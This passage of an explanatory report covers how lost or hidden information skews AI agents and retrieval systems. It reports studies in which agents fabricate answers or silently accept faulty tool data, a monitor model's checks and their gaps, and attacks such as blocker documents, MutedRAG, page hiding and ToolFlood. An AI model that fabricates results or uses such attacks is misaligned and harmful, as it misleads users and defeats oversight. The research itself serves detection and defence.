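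"Expected" means the average over many random losses, so a single loss can give a different result. There are 252 ways to choose which five reviews survive. Exactly three are unfavourable in 120 of them, and the unfavourable reviews become a minority in 66, so random loss would reverse the majority about 26% of the time. It would produce the extreme result of 20% unfavourable in only six cases, or about one in 42.

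Having more reviews protects against random loss but not against selective loss. If a thousand people have reviewed the hotel in the same proportions and half of the reviews are lost at random, the unfavourable share of the rest will usually be within about three percentage points of 60%. But if the five hundred missing reviews are all unfavourable, the share falls to 20%, as before.

A short formula covers both cases. Let *p* be the true share of unfavourable reviews, *a* the fraction of unfavourable reviews that survive, and *b* the fraction of favourable ones that do. The share that the agent sees is

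*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel and the result is *p*, however small they are. An agent could lose 90% of a large collection evenly and still see roughly the right balance. In the selective case above, *a* is 1/6 and *b* is 1, which gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. Removing three of the ten reviews is enough to change the verdict if all three are unfavourable, because the agent then sees three unfavourable reviews and four favourable ones.

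This quantifies the earlier point that an attacker needs some influence over which information disappears. An attacker who can block half of a small collection but cannot choose which half may get the desired majority about a quarter of the time, and would almost never get it with a large collection. An attacker who can choose the documents, or block a website known to publish mostly unfavourable reviews, does not have to depend on chance.

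The calculation describes the evidence, and the model's answer may not match it exactly. The model may have learned the hotel's reputation in training, give more weight to one detailed complaint than to four short compliments, or answer that five reviews are too few to judge by. None of the experiments above removed documents based on their content, so they don't measure how much an answer changes when the balance of evidence changes.

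### Gaps that nobody planned

Under the formula, bias arises whenever the chance that a document is missing is related to its content, and this often happens without an attacker. For example, an ordinary fault in the part of the price database that stores recent sales could have produced the misleading supplier report.

Some everyday gaps in a model's sources are mild. Joren and colleagues found that shortening the retrieved text from 10,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) to 6,000 to fit a limit made practically no difference to how often the context was sufficient, and shortening it to 2,000 made a modest difference. Context can also be insufficient before it is shortened. In Musique, one of their three question collections, this was true of 55.4% of the cases, although each question came with twenty passages chosen by the collection's makers.

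Website owners deliberately create gaps in training data, which is a legitimate choice and not an attack. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that tells automated programs, called crawlers, which pages they may fetch. Anthropic states that its crawler respects these instructions when it gathers training data, and that it does not access pages behind a password, login or CAPTCHA. A publisher can therefore keep its articles out of that data, perhaps because it wants to sell them or reduce the traffic to its servers.

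Such choices can still bias what remains available. If careful publishers close their sites more often than careless ones do, then *a* and *b* in the formula differ, and the open material becomes less reliable than the web as a whole. No one has chosen this result, because each publisher decides only about its own pages. The size of the bias on a given subject depends on who closes their pages and how much of the same information appears elsewhere. Little is lost when a site closes off a news report that many open sites repeat, but a local newspaper's investigation may have no substitute.

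Reliable sources may also be missing because nobody ever wrote them. Researchers who study search engines use the term "data void" for a subject on which a search finds little or nothing of quality, which might be a rumour from this morning or an obscure phrase that only one group uses. A search engine will still return the best matches it has, and a chatbot that uses them may repeat a false claim because none of the results contradicts it. The model receives much the same input as it would if someone had removed the contradicting documents, but a data void is not in itself an attack.

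The distinction matters when people investigate a bad answer. If a chatbot repeats a propaganda site's account of a minor event, the site's owners may have planted the text for chatbots to find, better sources may have blocked crawlers, or no one else may have written about the event. An attacker who hid better documents from the system's index could produce the same answer. An investigator can't tell from the answer's text which of these happened, and would have to find out what the system could have retrieved at the time and why it didn't.

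## Which tool failures do agents fail to notice?

Agents usually notice an obvious tool failure, such as one that returns an error message, but are much more likely to miss a subtle one. Several research groups measured this difference in 2026 by injecting faults into agents' tools. Unless stated otherwise, the faults below imitate ordinary breakdowns, not attacks.

### Nine ways for a tool to fail

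The half-read revenue table described earlier comes from RetryRealistic, a test environment that Kaynar and colleagues built. Its agents work with real files, databases, shell commands and a small local web server. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven across the 30 tasks. Each task has a known correct answer and a second way to reach it, so a careful agent can often work around a fault.

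In each faulted run, a program waits for a specific tool call, such as reading a file, and makes it fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up half the time when the agent retries, while the other six faults persist. The researchers ran four agents through 525 faulted runs each, or 2,100 in total. A separate language model compared every final answer with the correct one. The table gives the results for all four agents together, as percentages of runs.

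| Fault | On retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Persists | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | Persists | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | Persists | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | Clears half the time | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | Clears half the time | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | Persists | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
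| Command fails | Persists | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Not found | Persists | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
| Database locked | Clears half the time | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Partial data and denied permission both left agents without a correct answer in most runs. Agents fabricated an answer in 63% of the failures with partial data, but in only 16% of the failures after a denied permission, where they otherwise admitted the failure. The success rate after a denied permission was very low partly because a rule stopped agents from changing a file's permissions themselves. Without that rule, one agent, DeepSeek-V4, went from 9.7% correct to 81.9%.

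The 38.3% for partial data probably understates the danger, because the fault changed what the agent saw in only 223 of the 324 runs. In the others, the agent never made the targeted call, or the result contained nothing the program could degrade. However, the fault cuts rows from tables but rescales the numbers in web responses, so some of the fabrications came from altered data rather than missing data.

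Fabrication rates also differed by agent, from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 18.7% for the large Llama 3.1 model, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 25.9% for the small Llama 3.1 model. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-data runs. Haiku was correct more than three times as often as the small Llama, but about half of its failures were fabrications, compared with a third of the small Llama's. A more capable agent can therefore fail less often but be more likely to mislead when it does fail.

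Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, the type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the choice of model about 4%. Both figures are small, so neither predicts well how a single run will end. The comparison also depends on which four models they tested. None was at the frontier in November 2026, since the Llama models date from 2024 and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025.

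### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found little sign that agents fabricate as a last resort after several failed retries. In runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated 20.7% of the time, while agents that retried it three or more times did so 7.0% of the time and reported failure honestly 82.2% of the time.

This comparison does not show that retrying protects an agent. A truncated table arrives without an error, so it never counts as a visibly failing call, and runs with partial data tend to fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. The researchers therefore did a separate count of how often agents repeated the affected call when a tool returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs (91%), agents repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs were too few to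 show whether repeating the call helps. When a tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data as valid on first sight, without retrying the call or mentioning a problem, and then bases an answer on that data.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence for this than the retry counts. For 27 of the tasks, the researchers made the same tool fail persistently at the same point and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The share of correct answers rose in the same order, from 42.0% to 55.6% and 60.5%. Agents were probably more likely to look for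 the second route when the tool's response made it clear that they had no data.

This supports the earlier suggestion that partial loss can be more misleading than total loss, but the effect varied in size between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the explicit denial, while the small Llama model's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

### A monitor that checks the answer

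Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second language model that supervises the agent. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent advice, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor checks it in four ways:

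1. Ordinary program code picks out the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool's output.
2. If the answer contains no value that the code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For totals, averages and counts, the code repeats the calculation from the retrieved rows and objects if the results differ.
4. For the remaining cases, the language model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

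An objection sends the answer back to the agent, which can revise it once. An earlier version simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, because the model could not verify the facts it was judging.

The final version reduced fabrication from 17.3% of runs to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger model advising weaker ones. For Haiku, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Supervision added 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's own 11 steps.

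With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It did not act in 224 of the 324 runs because it responds only to errors, and a truncated table doesn't produce one. The arithmetic check cannot help much either. In the revenue example, the rows the agent received add up to the total it reported, so repeating the sum confirms the wrong answer.

### How often agents report a problem

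A wrong final answer does not show whether the agent missed the fault or noticed it and failed to deal with it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured noticing separately, using 24 simulated tasks in areas such as share trading, travel booking and vehicle control. Six models went through 1,920 trials. The fault occurred at most once in each trial, and the tools worked normally afterwards.

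Three of the faults were loud: a timeout, a tool that was no longer available, and an error caused by a renamed parameter. In the quiet fault, the call succeeded but returned a wrong result, such as a number 20–60% too high or too low, or a list with an item missing. A language model that didn't know whether a fault had occurred then read the tool's result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

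Agents treated loud faults as a problem in 91.3% of trials and quiet ones in 58.8%. The rates for the three loud faults were within a percentage point of each other, although the faults call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to whether there is an error message than to what a tool returns.

Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with quiet faults, but also in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the relevant call had succeeded. Some of the apparent detections must therefore be remarks the agent would have made anyway, or mistakes by the judging model, which agreed with a human coder in 86% of cases.

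A rough correction is possible if these background reports are equally common in faulty trials and independent of real detection. Let *d* be the true detection rate and *b* the background rate. The observed rate is then

*d* + (1 − *d*)*b*,

because an agent that misses the fault may still report a problem for another reason. With *b* at 26.8%, the true detection rate comes to about 44% for quiet faults and 88% for loud ones. On this estimate, agents missed more than half of the quiet faults.

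The background rate also limits how useful an agent's complaints are as an alarm. Suppose that one trial in a hundred contains a quiet fault and that agents complain at the same rates as they did here. In every 10,000 trials, the 100 faulty ones would produce about 59 complaints and the other 9,900 about 2,650, so only about 2% of complaints would come from trials with a fault.

Another of Kraishan's measures covers what an agent did in the simulated environment, such as placing an order, but not what it told the user. An agent asked to write a report could give a badly wrong figure and still score perfectly. Quiet faults seemed harmless by this measure. After a quiet fault, agents left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, almost as often as two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%).

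### Stale, empty and impossible results

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agent setups and found a similar divide across a wider range of faults. It used 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault. Four types are outright tool failures (timeouts, server errors, denied permissions and renamed fields), four are defects in the data (stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty), and four are attacks that add malicious text. The agents passed 184 of 200 tests with outright failures but only 95 of 200 with defective data.

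In one scenario, the user asked for India's most recent population figure, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's output included the year, but three of the five setups presented the figure as current. The other two gave a newer estimate of about 1.43 billion.

Of these faults, empty results most resemble removed information, and the agents passed only 21 of 50 tests with them. To pass, an agent had to treat an empty result as missing information, not as evidence that nothing exists. In the furniture maker's case, an agent might search the news for strikes at the supplier, get an empty result because the search service is faulty, and report that the supplier has good labour relations.

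Mazumder and Lia then added automatic retries to the weakest setup, which used Llama 3.3. Its pass rate rose from three in ten to ten in ten on timeouts, but fell from four in ten to three in ten on stale data. The retries run only when a call reports an error, and stale data doesn't produce an error.

These counts are imprecise. The same Llama setup, with no added protection, passed eight of the ten server-error tests in one round and five in another. The researchers also wrote the defective-data scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis. The models they tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, were mostly well behind the frontier by July 2026.

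More capable models show the same weakness on the ToolMaze benchmark. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used it to test nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each fault in the benchmark is either loud or quiet, and either temporary or permanent. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route, or stops for good reason. The table shows the models' average recovery rate when their instructions warned them that tools might fail.

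| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81% | 38% |
| Quiet | 28% | 18% |

The agents recovered from only 28% of temporary quiet faults, although a single retry would have fixed each one. Recovery was 37 percentage points lower for quiet faults than for loud ones, averaged over temporary and permanent faults.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in size, success on fault-free tasks rose by about 18 points, while recovery from faults rose by only about 5. The trend is loose because the models came from several developers and differed in more than size, but it suggests that developers cannot rely on larger models alone to solve the problem.

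### When a warning helps

Telling agents to be careful helped a lot in some experiments and not at all in others. In ToolMaze, asking agents to consider whether the returned data was coherent and usable raised task success under temporary quiet faults from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75% to 27.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kraishan asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result, but detection did not improve, with or without extended thinking. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to invent a value, fabrication after a denied permission fell from 15% to 6%, but fabrication with partial data stayed about the same (38% before, 40% after).

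A warning may help mainly when the agent can see a defect, which would explain much of this pattern. Many of ToolMaze's quiet faults are conspicuous, such as physically impossible values, irrelevant responses and missing required fields. An agent that inspects such a result has a good chance of spotting the problem, but if a tool returns half of a well-formed table, nothing in the result shows that the rest is missing.

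In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned a usable one. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with a redaction marker, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. When the tool's response broke off before the value, only 3.5% were.

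Truncation was one of the least harmful quiet faults in this experiment, although it was the most harmful in RetryRealistic. The difference is that a cut-off balance leaves an obvious gap, while a table missing half its rows can still be totaled. Sethi and colleagues also reduced dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% by making the model state, before answering, whether the tool had returned a usable value. That instruction would probably help less with the shortened table, because the model could honestly say it had received usable data.

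### Newer models

More recent models still accept wrong results from tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) falsified search results, for example by naming a former German chancellor as the current one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the false answer about half the time. Some of this is reasonable, since people give agents search tools to correct and extend what the models remember. But the models also repeated the false answer to 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without a search.

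Quiet faults also occur in real services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found them in 11 of 15 public research databases. In their tests, three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 70.2% of runs with such faults.

These results make it unlikely that only old or small models have this weakness. They do not show how often agents fail to notice missing data, because Yang and colleagues replaced true statements with false ones, and the main fault in the other experiment was a database that ignored part of the request.

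### Does reasoning help?

Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps an agent notice faults. Kaynar and colleagues repeated their experiment without chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. Correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and honest failures fell by about the same amount. Fabrication rose for every model, and with partial data it rose from 38% to 52%.

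Kraishan compared reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they reply, with ordinary models from the same family. The reasoning models were 9.3 points less likely to treat a fault as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action after one. Both kinds of model recovered about equally often.

The two experiments compared different things. Kaynar and colleagues compared agents that wrote out some reasoning with agents that wrote none. Kraishan's ordinary models could still write between tool calls and were instructed to work step by step, so they resemble the normal agents in RetryRealistic more than the agents without chain of thought. It is quite possible that a little explicit reasoning helps and that long deliberation adds nothing more.

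The measures also differ. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer against the truth, whereas Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent wrote after the fault. Under Kraishan's measure, an agent that noticed the fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. This may affect reasoning models more, because they can work through their doubts before replying. That would help explain why they changed course more often while reporting fewer problems.

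Yang and colleagues found some reasoning traces in which the model questioned a tool's result and even mentioned the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. If the reasoning models in Kraishan's study did the same, that study underestimates how much they noticed, but users still would not have been warned.

The faults and models may account for some of the difference too. Three of Kraishan's four faults were loud, so the 9.3-point gap is not specific to quiet failures. The gap was clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the one model in both studies, it was 6.2 points and disappeared under a different statistical analysis. For DeepSeek it was 4.0 points, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

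Other experiments found mixed results on whether thinking helps. Yang and colleagues found that the thinking versions of two Qwen3 models repeated false results less often than the non-thinking versions. With search, the rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7% for the larger model and from 81.9% to 63.1% for the smaller. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave two DeepSeek V4 models a large thinking allowance on ToolMaze's quiet faults, which barely changed how many of the 80 tasks they completed. One model went from 14 to 13, and the other from 13 to 14.

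Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that training a model to use tools can make it more likely to invent them. They gave a small Qwen model questions for which it had no tool. Before training, it invented a tool or its output in 34.8% of cases. This rose to 41.4% after training without a reasoning step and to 90.2% after training with one. The study concerns invented tools rather than faulty results, but it shows that a model can learn to reason towards an answer when it should stop.

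These results suggest that reasoning helps when the model uses it to check a result, but that extra thinking time does not ensure that it does so. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested this more directly with 31 mathematics problems and a tool that gave one wrong result. Without a checking step, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72.4% of the affected problems and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 81.5%. When the researchers made the models reconsider every answer before submitting it, both solved all the affected problems. When checking was optional, the models solved 79–85% and called one of the two available checkers in only 7 of 54 trials.

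The perfect score came under easy conditions. The fault affected only one call, so in 11 of the 55 trials with required checking, the model repeated the call and received the right value. The problems were also simple enough to solve without a tool, so the result may not apply to tasks that need one.

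## Can an attacker make documents or tools disappear from retrieval?

Researchers have made documents and tools disappear in laboratory tests, though some methods work far better than others. An added document can make a model refuse to answer, a small edit can push a page down the search results, and many new tools can crowd out the legitimate ones. All the experiments below involve a deliberate attacker, unlike most of those in the previous two sections.

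### How a document misses the cut

Most RAG systems search by meaning and not only by exact words. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system computes the question's embedding in the same way and scores each document by how closely the two lists match. A common score is cosine similarity,

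*q* · *d* / (|*q*| |*d*|),

where *q* and *d* are the embeddings of the question and the document, treated as arrows in space. The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and usually much lower if the texts are unrelated. Researchers call the cut-off described earlier top-*k* retrieval, where *k* is the number of documents the model receives. Many of the experiments below set *k* to five.

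The score measures resemblance, not truth or importance, and a document's rank also depends on how other documents score. Suppose the furniture maker's buyer asks whether a supplier delivers on time, and the most useful document is a magazine article about late deliveries that ranks third. If *k* is five, the model receives it. An attacker could alter the article so that it falls out of the top five, or add three documents that score higher, which would move it to sixth place. In both cases, the article stays in the index but the model doesn't receive it.

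A document ranked *r* drops out of the top *k* results once *k* − *r* + 1 new documents outrank it. To remove every legitimate result, an attacker needs *k* new documents that all outrank the best legitimate one. However, one added document is enough to make some models ignore the evidence they have.

### Making the model refuse

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call such an addition a "blocker" document. Their attacker can add one document to the collection and keep editing it, but cannot see, change or delete any others. The attacker knows the exact question and can ask the system it many times, but doesn't know which embedding model or language model the system uses.

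The researchers used collections of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and 8.8 million web documents. With a blocker in the collection, six small open models stopped answering 28–73% of the questions they had answered before. The search returned the blocker for more than 97% of the targeted questions and for none of the others. The model still received four ordinary documents with it, and further tests showed that the blocker's content caused the refusals, rather than the loss of the document it displaced.

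The same blockers worked much less well on larger models they were not designed for, stopping 0–13% of answers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers aimed directly at GPT-4o stopped 10% of answers, and those aimed at GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each stopped 30%. But these direct tests used only ten questions per model, so their percentages represent one to three refusals each.

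A year later, *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MutedRAG, an attack that exploits models' safety training. The attacker cannot query the language model but can add text to the collection. This text triggers the model's refusal of dangerous requests, so the model also refuses the user's harmless question. With one added text per question and no knowledge of the retriever, the attack stopped GPT-4 from answering 79% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several documents, but only about 25% in two other sets. An attacker who knows the retriever can target several questions with one text.

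The models in both studies are now old. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two attacks on nine newer models, with and without a filter that screens documents for prompt injection. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against three of these models on questions answered from Wikipedia.

| Model | Blocker | Blocker, with filter | MutedRAG | MutedRAG, with filter |
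|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.7% | 5.8% | 74.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.6% | 5.7% | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

Newer models resist both attacks better, and the filter stops most of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. But the filter checks for signs of manipulation, such as instructions, and other attacks don't contain them. PoisonedRAG, an attack originally designed to plant wrong answers, succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 28.7% of cases with the filter on.

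The same paper introduces an attack in which the added document makes a harmless question look risky to answer. The attacker never queries the target system. Companies train their models to refuse similar kinds of request, so a document that works on one model often works on another. Across nine models and three sets of questions, the success rate after filtering was 67.3% higher than the average for the best earlier attacks. If those succeeded 30% of the time, for example, the new one would succeed about 50%.

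An attacker may not need to make the model refuse. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "soft failure", in which the model discusses the subject fluently but never commits to an answer. One added document per question caused this in more than 79% of cases, mostly on old open models such as Llama 2. Users would probably blame gaps in the collection, since a system that hasn't been attacked but has poor sources gives similar answers.

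These results complicate the case for training models to abstain, because an attacker can exploit a model's caution to suppress an answer. Shafran and colleagues found that the small model with the best overall trustworthiness score on a public benchmark was also the easiest to block. They compared only three models, so this is weak evidence of a general trade-off.

### Defences against refusal attacks

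One common defence measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Blockers in the 2024 study had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents, so a filter could separate them easily. Perplexity filtering also detected MutedRAG's texts, but it failed against the soft-failure documents, which read like normal prose.

Rewording the user's question reduced the success rate of blocker documents to 2–16%, although the search still returned most of them. Rewording also caused 5–14% of questions to go from answered to unanswered when there was no attack. It didn't help against MutedRAG, whose success rate on GPT-3.5 rose slightly, from 94.7% to 97.1%.

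Giving the model more documents had similarly mixed results. Going from five documents to ten reduced the success rate of blockers against Llama 2 7B from 66% to 51%, but made MutedRAG slightly more effective. Removing exact duplicates did nothing against MutedRAG, because each added text was different.

Shafran and colleagues also tested SecAlign and StruQ, two ways of training models to ignore instructions in retrieved documents. Blockers succeeded in only 5–20% of cases against SecAlign. StruQ usually made blockers more effective, although it made attacks that used explicit instructions less effective. Each test used only 20 questions.

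Some laboratory tests overstate how often such attacks succeed because they skip the search step and put the added text directly into the model's input. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) found that about a fifth of prompt-injection attacks on RAG systems failed because the search did not return the altered document. The blocker and MutedRAG experiments included the search step, so their success rates already account for such failures.

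### Hiding a document that already exists

A blocker has to reach the model to work, so a defender can look for it among the retrieved documents. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that keeps a document from being retrieved, which leaves no malicious text among the results. The attacker adds a short string of text to an existing document, as a Wikipedia contributor or forum commenter could. The attacker doesn't know which retriever will process the page, which documents it will compete with, or what users will ask.

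The attack can work without this knowledge because embedding models tend to place texts on the same topic close together. An addition that moves a page away from its topic in one model may do so in others.

The researchers altered all the relevant documents in four collections (economics, psychology, biology and robotics). They then measured recall, the share of relevant documents that the search returned. The table shows average recall in the first fifty results.

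| Retriever | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 37.5% | 15% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 11% |
| Jina Embeddings v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 6% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | 5% |
| Granite Embedding R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 1% |

These effects are modest. Even the most vulnerable retriever kept about 85% of its original recall, so an attacker could not count on making a particular page disappear. But the figures may understate the risk for systems that pass only a few documents to the model. A page that slipped from third place to tenth would still count as found here, while a model given only the top five documents would not receive it.

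Trying to hide a page can also make it easier to retrieve. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model the user's question and asked it to write text that would lower the page's rank when added to it. Average recall rose for all seven retrievers, possibly because the model tended to write text related to the question, which made the page a better match.

Many larger systems have a reranker, a second model that examines the search results more closely and reorders them. It can't restore a page that the first search left out. In tests with two retriever-reranker combinations, the quality of the final ranking still fell in nearly every case, though usually only slightly.

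The researchers point out that most defences for retrieval systems inspect what the search returned, leaving "the documents not retrieved in the shadow". Inspecting the results makes sense against poisoning, because a planted document does harm only if the search returns it. But when an attacker hides a page, the documents that reach the model may all be genuine, like the records in the supplier example.

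Perplexity didn't expose the altered pages either. In collections of around 50,000 documents, no more than about 11% of the altered pages ranked among the hundred texts with the highest perplexity. The researchers know of no existing defence that applies to their attack.

That may be too pessimistic, because the altered page is still in the index. The added text raised every page's perplexity above that of its earlier version, so a system that kept old versions might detect the change. A human editor might also notice it, since in the paper's example, an article on ageing ends with a string of unrelated programming terms. But legitimate edits can also raise perplexity, and the researchers suggest that harmless edits may sometimes hide pages by accident.

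### Crowding out the legitimate tools

Agents with many tools face a similar cut-off. A catalogue may list thousands of tools, too many to describe in one prompt, so the system compares the user's request with the tools' descriptions and shows the model only the closest few. Most earlier attacks tried to make the model choose the attacker's tool from this shortlist. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), for example, the attacker publishes a tool with a description that makes agents prefer it to legitimate tools that do the same job. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) instead fills the whole shortlist with the attacker's tools, leaving the agent no legitimate tool to choose.

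The researchers assume an attacker who can publish up to hundreds of tools in an open catalogue and has examples of the requests to target, but cannot see the existing tools or use the system's retriever. They tested ten kinds of task, such as finding a film or planning a route, with a shortlist of five tools.

One attack added an average of 145 tools per task to a catalogue of 11,759, or about 1.2%. The added tools filled all five places on the shortlist for 91% of new requests of the same kind, and the agent chose one of them in 95–96% of cases. Adding 200 tools at random never filled the shortlist, so the attack depends on matching the tools to the requests, not just on adding many of them. It hides the legitimate tools only for one kind of task.

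It is less clear how well a smaller flood works, because two results are hard to reconcile. In one comparison, 30 added tools filled the shortlist for 84–88% of requests. In a breakdown by task, with the same catalogue and also 30 added tools, the rate ranged from 16% to 72% and averaged about 41%.

The language model offered little protection, since GPT-4o declined to call any tool in only 7% of cases under attack, compared with 2% normally. The experiment ended when the agent chose a tool, so it did not measure what the agent would have told the user. Jawad and Brunel assumed that the added tools did nothing useful, so the task would fail, but they note that a real attacker's tools could also do harm.

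Six defences were tested against 100 added tools. The table shows how often the attacker's tools filled the shortlist and how often GPT-4o chose one.

| Defence | Shortlist filled | Attacker's tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Adding keyword search | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Favouring variety in the shortlist | 40.2% | 74.6% |
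| Favouring reputable publishers | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The filter had no effect because the descriptions contained no instructions. Favouring variety brought some legitimate tools back into the results, but the agent still usually chose one of the attacker's. The limit per publisher worked best, though the attacker's tools could still take two of the five places, and the agent chose them about as often as it would have by picking at random. In this test, all the added tools came from one account. An attacker with several accounts could get around the limit, so it works only if publisher identities are hard to fake.

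The reputation test also favoured the defence because it gave every legitimate tool a perfect reputation and every added tool a low one. In a real catalogue, a new legitimate tool would also have little reputation.

A longer shortlist weakened the attack somewhat. When the attacker planned for a shortlist of five tools and the system used ten, the added tools filled the whole list for 52% of requests instead of 82%, but the agent still chose one of them 80% of the time. Jawad and Brunel limit their claims to open catalogues where anyone can publish.

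### The overlap with poisoning

All of these attacks mix poisoning with removal, since they add text to take something away. Blockers and ToolFlood overlap most with poisoning, because deleting the added items restores the system. Hiding a page is closer to removal, because the harm comes from losing a genuine document. Deleting the altered page would only complete the attack, so the defender has to restore the original text.

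Researchers usually classify attacks on RAG by the harm that added documents cause. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they target accuracy, fairness or privacy, and notes that many involve injecting malicious documents. Availability is not one of its main categories.

The experiments on hiding pages and tools also didn't measure the final answer, so they don't show that an attacker could steer it. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) did measure answers. Its attack adds accurate but one-sided passages to sources that a RAG system collects. The attacker cannot see or change the existing documents. The new passages match the question closely and take places in the retrieved results that would have gone to other views.

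The main test used 452 controversial questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages, and the model received five passages per question. The attack removed between 15% and 98% of the relevant ordinary passages from the search results, depending on whether the attacker added one, five or ten passages. As in the hotel example, passages on one side of the question became less likely to reach the model than passages on the other.

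To measure the effect on answers, Wu and Saxena scored texts by their slant. They took passages with different opinions on a question, found the direction in which the passages' embeddings differed most, and used another text's position along that direction as its score. On 350 passages, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposition.

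All three models' answers, including GPT-4.1's, shifted towards the attacker's side by similar amounts, even though the prompt told them to think critically about their sources. The effect was smaller on two other sets, whose questions were narrower, because it is hard to write an accurate but one-sided passage about a question with a single factual answer.

Fact-checking did not expose the passages the attacker added. An automatic checker could not judge most sentences in either the added passages or the ordinary ones. Of the sentences it could judge, it rated 73–79% as supported in the added passages and 63% in the ordinary ones. The checker makes mistakes, so this doesn't prove that every added passage was accurate, but a filter for falsehoods would have removed more of the ordinary material than of the attacker's.

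Wu and Saxena also tested three existing methods that rerank results to include more varied perspectives. The best reduced the shift in answers by about 40%, and the worst by about 5%. These methods also discarded useful passages, because a passage can differ from the others without being relevant.

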